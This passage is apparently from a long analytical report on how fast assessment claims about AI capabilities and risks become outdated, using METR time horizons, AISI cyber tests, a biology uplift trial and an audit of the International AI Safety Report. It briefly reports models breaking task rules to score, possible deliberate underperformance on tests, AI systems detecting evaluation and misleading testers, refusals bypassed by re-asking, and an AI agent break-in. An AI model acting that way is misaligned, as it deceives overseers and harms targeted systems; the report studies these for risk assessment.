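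METR changed its method between the two measurements, but this makes little difference to the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose only from 56 minutes to 60 under Time Horizon 1.1. In March 2026, METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Cutting the 12-hour figure by another 20% would still leave 9.6 hours.

The confidence interval matters more, because if Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was five hours, the bottom of its range, the claim about a full working day still held in February 2026. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as Lee reported. But even growth from one hour to five in a year means a doubling every 157 days, faster than the old trend of every seven months. The old trend could have held only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was also well above an hour.

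### Why claims about reliability last longer

Many decisions depend on whether a model succeeds nearly every time. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. That gap is log₂(289 ÷ 27), or about 3.4 doublings.

The logistic curve is symmetrical, so success should fall from 50% to 20% over another 3.4 doublings of task length. The same steps apply in reverse when models improve and the task stays the same. For success on a fixed task to rise from 20% to 80%, the horizon must therefore double about 6.8 times:

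6.8 × 120 days ≈ 820 days, or 27 months

At 207 days per doubling, it would take almost four years, and at 89 days it would take about 20 months. Over the same 27 months, a stated 50% horizon would come to be off by a factor of more than 100.

This calculation assumes that the slope of the curve stays the same as models improve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noted that METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubling times of 212 and 213 days, which supports the assumption on average. But the gap between the two horizons varies a lot between models. Ord put it at about two doublings, which means that models would go from doing a task half the time to doing it 80% of the time in 14 months, but for GPT-5 the gap was 2.45 doublings.

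Ord's title refers to a different explanation of why success falls with length. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate halves with each further stretch of H:

success rate = 2^(−L/H)

This half-life describes how an agent fails during a task, not how long claims about AI last. Under the half-life model, success would rise from 20% to 80% in 2.9 doublings, or 11 months at 120 days each. But the model would give Claude Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR measured, and GPT-5 one of 44 minutes, compared with a measured 25. For these two AI systems, at least, the slower estimate fits better.

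OpenAI's records of its own research provide a check on real work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's agents completed tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the log-odds of success kept rising at those rates, going from 20% to 80% would take between 15 and 19 months. OpenAI measured its own systems, and seven months is a short period to extrapolate from, but the result is again far longer than the four months it takes a stated horizon to become wrong by a factor of two.

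An 80% success rate may still be much too low for someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised. On Claude Opus 4.5's curve, moving from 50% to 95% success would take 7.3 doublings, or about 29 months at 120 days each. This estimate is less trustworthy, because a few tasks with faulty marking could keep scores below 95% however good the models became.

### When the tasks are too short for the models

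To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can't do, and the best models fail very few of the tasks it has. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14. METR timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest. The extra tasks lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, which still left a range of about 3 to 12 hours.

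METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The safest way to use such a value is to treat it as "at least 16 hours". The second formula then gives the longest time a claim is likely to last. With a doubling time of 120 days, the claim that models usually fail at month-long tasks would last at most

120 × log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 406 days, or 13 months

Cheating also makes task length harder to measure. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model broke the rules of a task. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at 120 days per doubling, so quoting only one would mislead readers.

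On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

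New tasks can make an old figure out of date even if no new model appears. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that the horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August. Three months later, Time Horizon 1.1 raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. This meets the 50% threshold in the proposed update signal, but the signal also requires the change to exceed the margin of error, and the two confidence intervals overlap heavily. Anyone comparing a horizon from the November 2026 tasks with an older one should first check how much the new tasks changed the estimate for the same model.

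### Whether software tasks represent other work

METR's tasks are easier to mark than most real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that they are too artificial to show much about automation. A computer scores all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of limited resources. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people.

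METR partly accepts this, saying in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its human times are probably too long because the people it tested knew less about each task than a professional would about their own job. If the times are all too long by a similar factor, the horizons are too long as well, but the doubling time is still right. Witkin's objection to the sample therefore weakens a claim such as "models can do a day's work" more than it weakens an estimate of how fast that claim goes out of date. However, ErnestScribbler points out that the doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

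Company data suggest that AI systems can handle much longer tasks in tests than in real work. Naam calculated that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant and task length doubled every 120 days, real work would trail the benchmark by around 20 months.

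Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time had more than doubled in seven months. Claims that AI rarely succeeds at long research tasks are going out of date much faster than claims that people still need to check its work.

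Success rates also vary with the type of work. In one breakdown, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR found a similar weakness in judgement in its November tests. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A doubling time from software tasks is a poor basis for dating claims about work that depends on judgement.

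### If progress speeds up

Both formulas assume a constant doubling time, which may be wrong if AI is now speeding up its own development. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain.

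If the whole field sped up 1.9 times, a doubling time of 120 days would fall to 63, and a claim expected to last a year would last just over six months. But the finding covers one company, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report because it considered the data proprietary (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the acceleration look larger. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

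A milder acceleration is easy to include. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one is 10% shorter, three doublings take 325 days instead of 360. The 6.8 doublings needed to raise success on a fixed task from 20% to 80% would take about 20 months instead of 27. For a claim that is only one or two doublings from going out of date, the uncertainty in today's horizon matters more than whether progress is speeding up.

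## Why risk claims age differently from capability claims

A claim about risk can go out of date for more reasons than a claim about capability because it depends on more facts. An AI model can become much better at finding security flaws without making hospitals any less safe, for example if hospitals get to use it first and repair their own systems. Risk can also rise suddenly without any change in the model if its developer lets anyone download it.

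It helps to divide a risk claim into four parts: what models can do, who has access to them, which safeguards hold and how exposed the target is. The claim "criminals with little training are unlikely to use AI to break into hospital networks" might rest on these four statements:

- **Capability.** Models can't carry out such an attack without expert help.
- **Access.** The models that come closest run only on their developers' servers.
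- **Safeguards.** Those developers block most requests for help with attacks.
- **Target.** Most hospitals repair known flaws before criminals can exploit them.

When a claim about what models can't do goes out of date, it is nearly always because models have improved. A risk claim can come to understate the risk, but it can also come to overstate it if safeguards improve or targets become better defended.

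### Adding the rates

Suppose that a risk claim holds only while all its parts hold, and that each part goes stale independently and at a constant rate. The chance that the claim still holds is then the product of the chances for its parts, so the rates add. For three parts with half-lives H₁, H₂ and H₃, the half-life H of the whole claim is given by

1/H = 1/H₁ + 1/H₂ + 1/H₃

As an illustration, take half-lives of 6 months for capability, 12 for safeguards and 24 for the target, and assume that access doesn't change:

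1/H = 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 7/24

H = 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 months

The whole claim has a shorter half-life than any of its parts. If access could also change, with a half-life of 12 months, the whole claim's half-life would be about 2.7 months.

In the three-part example, the capability part would fail first in four of seven cases, so an assessor with little time should check it first. But even if the assessor kept it perfectly up to date, the claim's half-life would rise only to eight months, because safeguards and targets would still change.

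### When the sum is wrong

Adding the rates overstates the decay if the parts tend to fail together. A new model might be better at attacks and also able to get around an old safeguard, so one release would make two parts stale. If the safeguard and target parts failed only when the capability part did, the whole claim would have a half-life of six months. With some overlap, the half-life would be between 3.4 and 6 months.

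Changes can also cancel out. If attackers and defenders both get a stronger model, the statements about capability and about the target may both need rewriting while the overall risk stays about the same. The conclusion about risk could then stay accurate for longer than any of the statements it was based on.

A large rise in AI capability may produce a smaller rise in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports how forecasters would respond if a future study found that AI made novices five times as successful at laboratory work. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only their judgement, but it shows why an assessor shouldn't assume that risk rises by the same factor as capability.

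The sum can also understate the decay, because it covers only the parts that somebody thought to list. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that a safety argument based on tests assumes the testers have considered every important route to harm. If the testers missed one, the claim may fail even though all the listed parts still hold.

### Cyberattacks

The capability part has changed especially fast for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures time horizons on cyber tasks much as METR does on software tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time, measured at 80% success, was 4.7 months. AISI published both estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and added that two newer models,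 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends.

The November estimate implied that a stated horizon would be too low by a factor of almost three after a year. The February estimate implied a factor of almost six. Claims about trends usually last longer than this one did. It may have gone out of date quickly partly because AISI had data on few models, and even fewer for its older estimates, so the eight-month figure from November may have been wrong from the start. The February figure depended less on any single model, since leaving one out moved it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

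AISI couldn't tell whether the two newer models marked a faster trend, partly because its tasks were too easy for them. Only six of the tasks took a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Without that limit, the success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

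Capability can also jump without a new product, so an assessor who waits for a new model name before checking would miss the change. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

These results provide much less evidence about the target, because the simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to them. Researchers would need to test models against well-defended systems to update that part of the claim.

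OpenAI's risk ratings for its models also changed quickly. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra the first to reach "Critical", the next level up. A statement in February that no OpenAI model had been rated above "High" would have been out of date in less than seven months. But these dates are a poor measure of how fast the capability grew, because OpenAI applied the "High" label as a precaution, without having established that the model had reached that level.

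### Access and the lag of open models

The average lag of open models behind closed ones has been fairly stable, although any release can change the lag. Epoch AI put the average at three months, or about 7 ECI points, up to October 2025. The average since January 2026 is four months. Open and closed models improved at similar rates, so the distance between them changed little. The three-month claim still holds under the stricter of the signals proposed earlier, which counts a claim as out of date only when the lag halves or doubles.

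A more recent comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), gives a similar result. It puts the lag in early December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, both open models.

The average lag for open-weight models doesn't apply equally to every skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months for models released in 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a later figure for GLM-5.3, near the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a furniture assembly test.

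The risk from open models can grow even if their lag behind closed models stays the same. If they stay four months behind, they will be able to do in August what closed models could do in April, however dangerous that is. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have brought open models to the same level of cyber capability between August and November. The UK's AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat that jump. In a joint assessment in July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the newly released Kimi K3 was still well below the latest closed models.

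An assessment that judged a risk to be low because developers could block misuse would need revising as soon as an open model had the same capability. Once an open model is out, its developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the copies. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. In a long simulated attack, the open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 and cost $46 rather than about $85.

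### What an old biology trial still supports

Evidence about biological risk arrives much more slowly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, 77 of them could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if those filters failed.

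Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and when the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to a large increase. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

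Even in 2025, this result didn't rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish when they planned the trial. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models are now old. GPT-5, which participants received partway through the trial, was a full generation behind the leading model by June 2026. What the trial still supports depends on the claim:

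| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models did not greatly increase the share of novices who completed the core tasks | Still good as a record |
| Few novices complete the core tasks with only the internet | Probably still good, because it doesn't depend on AI models |
| A high score on a biology benchmark doesn't prove that a model helps novices in a laboratory | Still good as a warning about benchmarks |
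| AI does not help novices with laboratory work | Unsupported for current models |

There is some reason to expect a different result today. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA on a computer and then joining them in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 of the 60 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials but only 12 as succeeding, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. The 12 successes were therefore 41% of the people who could have succeeded, and bad advice from the models explained part of the failure.

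According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks.

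Earlier studies of planning and analysis had already found larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Neither result shows that novices could carry out the whole process themselves.

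The claim that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory has lasted mainly because nobody seems to have retested it with 2026 models. Only a new trial could settle the question. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still cited the 2025 trial for laboratory work and described the evidence as mixed. One of the people who ran that trial argued in a post for METR (2026) that researchers should ideally repeat such studies every six months. Setting up the first one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, though adding another model to an existing trial is fairly easy.

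### Precautionary designations

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. The companies did this before Hong and colleagues published their results.

The trial doesn't contradict that decision. The companies acted because they couldn't rule out serious help, and a small trial with a wide margin of error can't rule it out either. To withdraw a precaution, a developer would need good evidence that a particular model gives little help, and would need new evidence for each later model. Such designations may therefore stay in place for a long time even if nobody ever demonstrates the danger. An assessor shouldn't cite them as proof that models can produce biological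 weapons, or the trial as proof that the companies overreacted.

### Safeguards and ratings of a single model

Some risk ratings apply to only one model. Developers report on a new model's tests and risks in a system card. In a system card from July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as "very low". In one from September, it rated that risk as "low". Both ratings could be correct because they describe different models, but anyone who applied the July rating to Anthropic's models in general would have been too optimistic by September. The two ratings also don't show how fast the risk is growing, since a rating can change because of better tests or wider use as well as greater capability.

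Such a rating can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart say it also assumes that the test tasks are a good substitute for the dangerous ones and that the testers got the model to show everything it could do. If somebody later finds a better way to prompt the model, the old rating loses some of its support. When the risk is misalignment, a model might also deliberately do badly on the tests.

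One success is enough to refute the claim that nobody can get past a filter, just as it is for a claim that models can't do something. But the claim about the filter may become true again if the developer of a closed model repairs it, which isn't possible with an open model. Testers also need to check safeguards with ordinary users, since 89.6% of participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards.

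### When no harm is known

Assessments often say there is no known case of a particular harm. A single documented incident makes such a claim permanently false. For example, "no AI agents are known to have broken into an outside company's systems during a test" was no longer true after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026.

A quiet period is weaker evidence than it seems. If incidents happen at a constant average rate and none has occurred in n months, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

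3 ÷ n incidents per month

After 12 months without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.25 a month, which would mean a 78% chance of at least one incident in the next six months (1 − e^(−0.25 × 6)). The true rate could also be close to zero, and a year without incidents isn't enough to tell which. If more people start using more capable models, that year is an even poorer guide to future risk.

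The absence of known attacks also doesn't show that none have happened. Victims may not notice an attack or may keep it private, so a claim that no attack has happened can be false for months before anyone finds out.

A claim that no harm has occurred needs its own review date because, unlike new models and higher scores, a continued absence of harm isn't announced. The assessor has to search for cases again, and should record the date of the last search. The assessor should also ask why no harm has occurred. In 2024, the absence of a certain kind of cyberattack might have meant that models couldn't carry it out. If they now can, any continued lack of known cases is much less reassuring.

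## Checking an old assessment claim by claim

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is a good assessment to check because it is nearly two years old and has a clear evidence cutoff, 5 December 2024. Bengio and the other contributors also warned that evidence on AI capabilities quickly becomes outdated, and that no comprehensive, up-to-date index of those capabilities existed. The Epoch Capabilities Index has since partly filled that gap, so the claim about an index now needs revising.

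Nobody seems to have published an assessment of how the first edition's claims have held up. The closest thing is the second edition by Bengio and colleagues, which includes updates since the first in every section. These updates cover whole topics, so someone who relied on a particular sentence in January 2025 still has to work out whether it holds.

### Ten claims from January 2025

The table lists one claim on each of ten subjects. For each claim, it gives a signal that would make the claim stale, the first published evidence of that signal, and the number of months from the cutoff to that evidence. The audit stops in October 2026, 22 months after the cutoff.

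| Subject | Claim in brief | Type | Signal | First evidence | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | AI can't carry out multi-day programming or research projects alone | Inability | A 50% time horizon longer than a working day | Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours (February 2026) | 14 |
| Software engineering | The top system solves 45% of a subset of SWE-bench | Current score | A clearly higher score | OpenAI's o3 (December 2024) | Under 1 |
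| Mathematics and science | AI can solve textbook problems at up to graduate level | Ability | Withdrawal or correction of the results | None found | Still good |
| Abstract reasoning | AI lacks the abstract reasoning of humans, some scientists argue | Inability | Success on a test that experts had thought out of reach | OpenAI's o3 (December 2024) | Under 1 |
| Cyberattacks | Published systems have not broken into real networks on their own | Inability | A documented break-in by AI agents acting alone | The attack on Hugging Face (July 2026) | 19 |
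| Biological misuse | Nobody has published a test of novices doing laboratory work with AI | Missing evidence | Publication of such a test | The trial by Hong and colleagues (early 2026) | About 14 |
| Loss of control | By broad consensus, current AI lacks the necessary capabilities | Inability | AI outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it | None found | Still good |
| Jobs | AI is likely to displace workers, but how many and when is uncertain | Forecast | None possible | None | Still good |
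| Safeguards | No current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs | Limit of safeguards | A safeguard that independent testers repeatedly fail to get past | None found | Still good |
| Open and closed models | Some state-of-the-art models are open | Lag | The average lag of open models doubles | None found | Still good |

Ten hand-picked claims can illustrate the method, but they can't show how fast claims about AI go out of date in general. The signals also reflect hindsight. Ideally, an auditor would have written them in January 2025, before seeing what happened. Earlier evidence may exist for some claims, so the last column gives the longest each claim could have lasted under its signal.

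Two claims were stale before the edition came out, both because of o3. In his note at the front, Bengio listed SWE-bench among the tests on which o3 had done significantly better than earlier models. The edition dates the 45% score to August 2024, more than three months before the cutoff, and the score is still accurate for that date. It counts as stale here because many readers would have taken it as the best score available.

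The claim about long tasks is harder to judge. METR's twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is equivalent to a day and a half of work, but its confidence interval started at five hours. In the same month, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents still made basic errors that limited their usefulness in many contexts.

The biology claim was only that a certain kind of evidence was missing. The trial supplied that evidence and found no clear benefit from AI. The claim is therefore out of date in 2026, but this trial alone gives no new reason for alarm.

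The claim about loss of control still held because people eventually stopped the July 2026 attack. A statement that supported it held up less well, which an auditor who checked only the headline claim would have missed. In January 2025, the evidence had "not yet shed much light" on how likely AI systems were to learn to behave well only while being watched. By October, the first Key Update reported research suggesting that AI systems may detect when they are being tested and mislead the testers, according to the summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

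Safeguards have improved, but not in a way that contradicts the claim about them. In the foreword to the second Key Update, Bengio described better techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs. But better techniques can still be unreliable, and in 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute got past some of DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals simply by asking again.

The claim about open models gives no lag in months, so the signal, a doubling of the lag, uses Epoch AI's average of three months as its baseline. That average rose to four months in 2026, well short of doubling. The edition's example has gone out of date much faster than the claim. It named Llama 3.1 as a state-of-the-art open model, and several newer open models have since overtaken it.

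### How many claims were still good

Eight of the ten claims were still good after six months. The same eight were good after 12 months, and five after 22 months.

| Type of claim | Claims | Still good at 6 months | At 12 months | At 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Current score or lag | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
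| Limit of safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 8 (80%) | 8 (80%) | 5 (50%) |

The share of claims still good first fell to 50% in month 19, so the half-life of this set is 19 months. Even if the ten claims had been a random sample, finding five still good would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 19% to 81%. The rows for single types are even less reliable, since four of the six contain only one claim.

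The claims went out of date in clusters. One model made two of them outdated in December 2024, no others followed until February 2026, and then three more went out of date in about six months. Someone who checked the edition every month in 2025 would have found the same two problems each time and might have concluded that the other claims were safe.

The edition gave readers some help in finding the claims at risk of going out of date. In the chapters on current and future capabilities, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, daggers beside certain passages referred readers to Bengio's note about o3. Six of the ten claims come from those chapters, and five of the six have gone out of date. The other four come from passages without a dagger, and all still hold.

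The match is better than the daggers' coverage would suggest. Bengio's note said o3's results also mattered for jobs and loss of control, but the chapters on those subjects had no daggers. With only ten claims, the match could partly be luck, but it suggests that authors can often tell which chapters, though not which sentences, will go out of date fastest.

### Where coders would disagree

An equally reasonable reading could lead to different verdicts on several claims. The next table gives a second reading of seven claims. The readings of the claims on jobs, safeguards and open models stay the same.

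| Claim | Reading used above | Another reasonable reading | Verdict on the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Test tasks count | Only real projects count | Still good |
| Software engineering | Any clearly higher score | A score at least half as high again, or about 68% | Still stale in December 2024 (under 1 month), because o3 scored 71.7% |
| Mathematics and science | "Up to graduate level" describes what AI can do | "Up to graduate level" sets a limit | Stale by July 2025 (7 months) |
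| Abstract reasoning | Success on one hard test | Success on newer tests too | Stale in September 2026 (21 months) |
| Cyberattacks | AI agents acted alone | AI did most of the work | Stale in November 2025 (11 months) |
| Biological misuse | Any published test | A test that shows AI helps novices | Still good |
| Loss of control | No clear way of regaining control | People can't reliably direct or stop the system | Stale in July 2026 (19 months) |

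Some of these disagreements are about which evidence to trust. OpenAI's figures for October 2026 show its agents completing only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so a coder who trusts records of real work more than benchmarks would keep the claim about long tasks.

In the cyber case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against real organisations, while people made the main decisions. Whether that made the claim out of date depends on what "autonomously" means. The coders could agree on every fact about the campaign and still differ by eight months on when the claim stopped being true.

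Other disagreements come from the wording. "Up to graduate level" will probably always be true as a modest statement of what AI can do, but as a limit it was out of date by July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4.

The claim about abstract reasoning is harder to settle, because designers keep producing new tests. After o3's success, the best models at first scored 3% or less on each of the next two ARC-AGI tests. In March 2026, a coder could fairly say that AI still lacked something people have. By September, GPT-6 Astra had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but only with OpenAI's own memory features. A coder who counted only results from the standard setup would say the claim still holds.

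The two readings give the same final result, but for different reasons:

| Reading | Still good at 6 months | At 12 months | At 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 90% | 70% | 50% |

Both readings leave five claims standing, but only three of those are the same. The readings agree on six of the ten verdicts. Since each reading marks half the claims as stale, two coders who marked half at random would agree on about five. The usual correction for chance is therefore

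(0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2

Two auditors could both announce that half the claims had gone stale and barely agree on which half.

The second set of readings is deliberately different, so 0.2 is not an estimate of how well real coders would agree. Coders with written rules should agree much more closely, but the task is still difficult. Gringras and Salahshoor reached only 0.68 on the much narrower question of which model was a paper's main one. An audit should therefore have at least two coders and publish their separate verdicts as well as the total.

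### Claims that nothing can contradict

The jobs claim still stands because no result could have counted against it. The claim was that AI displaces workers but the timing is uncertain, so it would have been right whether AI had put millions of people out of work by October 2026 or employment had hardly changed.

Many of the edition's statements are too vague to go out of date easily. It says that AI capabilities could advance at any pace from "slow to extremely rapid", which covers almost every possible future except a decline. On biology, its claim that nobody had published a test with novices was out of date after about 14 months, but a vaguer statement in the same chapter, that the practical usefulness of AI for novices "remains uncertain", is still true.

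Bengio and the other contributors had good reasons to write like this. They disagreed about the pace of progress, and a narrower forecast would have hidden that. They also said that in many cases they were not putting forward confident views. The problem is the scoring, because a survival curve counts an untestable statement as a success every month.

Vague claims can greatly increase the share of claims that are still good. Without the jobs claim, that share would be four of nine, or 44%. With 20 more claims as vague as that one, it would be 25 of 30, or 83%, although the testable claims would have done no better. Comparing two assessments by their half-lives would therefore favor the one with vaguer claims.

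The simplest solution is to identify the untestable claims first and count them separately. An auditor would then report three numbers for each assessment: how many claims still hold, how many are out of date, and how many no evidence could contradict. This would stop an assessment's vague claims from making its specific ones look more durable. If a high share of the claims were untestable, the auditor would have to judge whether the assessment was appropriately cautious or evasive.

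A forecast can express uncertainty and still be testable. The same edition projected that, if trends continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use roughly 100 times as much computing power for training as the most compute-intensive models of 2023. Because the forecast gives a quantity and a date, readers can check it in 2027 if developers release enough information about their training.

Developers often don't release enough information for outsiders to check what they say about their models. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It used a six-field rubric to assess whether an outsider could check each claim using only what the developer had released with it. Only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable.

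The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of how the developer ran the test, and no access to the evaluation's materials or conditions. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to address them. The audit was a proof of concept, and another rubric could give a different share. Even with a random sample of 61 claims, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%.

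The other 79% of claims may be true. But if readers can't tell exactly what a developer measured, they can't repeat the measurement on a newer model to check whether the claim still holds. Such a claim may circulate for years because no later result is clearly comparable with it.

An assessment can be hard to check because its sources omit details. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* cited success rates of 100% and 80% for a language model in simulated tasks on producing and delivering biological agents. The contributors added that details of the tests were not available, so it was unclear how well the tests reflected the practical difficulties. They were right to add this, but without those details, an auditor in 2026 can't tell whether the percentages are out of date.

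### When progress is slower than predicted

All the outdated capability claims in the audit understated what AI could do. This is partly due to the choice of claims, since a claim that models can't do something nearly always errs by understating their abilities. Forecasts can also err by overstating them, when progress is slower than expected.

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of how AI might come to exceed human abilities by the end of 2027, largely by speeding up its own development. When they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they judged that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. They later revised that to "more like 75%".

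If the pace stays constant, the effect on a predicted date is

actual wait = predicted wait ÷ relative pace

A milestone placed 12 months ahead in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%. A milestone placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months and 32 months, so the revision to the grade alone moves that date by five months. These figures are rough, because progress accelerates in the scenario and a delay in one step could hold up everything that depends on it.

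Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their own forecast, and their single percentage combines predictions about very different things. But their verdict was unfavourable, which makes it more credible than a favourable one would have been. They could grade the forecast only because it made specific predictions with dates, rather than saying that AI might advance quickly or slowly.

Whether AI progress in a given year looks fast or slow depends on the forecast it is compared with. In 2025, AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted, but the time horizon grew faster than METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months. An audit should therefore record whether each outdated claim was too low or too high. A government may have prepared too little if it relied on a claim that was too low. Relying on one that was too high may have led it to spend money early or stop trusting later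 warnings.

Claims that are too high are also easier to overlook than claims that are too low. Developers announce new records, which quickly expose a low claim, but they rarely announce that a predicted milestone was missed. To find claims that were too high, the auditor has to list the dates in an assessment's forecasts and check what had happened by each one.

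## From half-life to update interval

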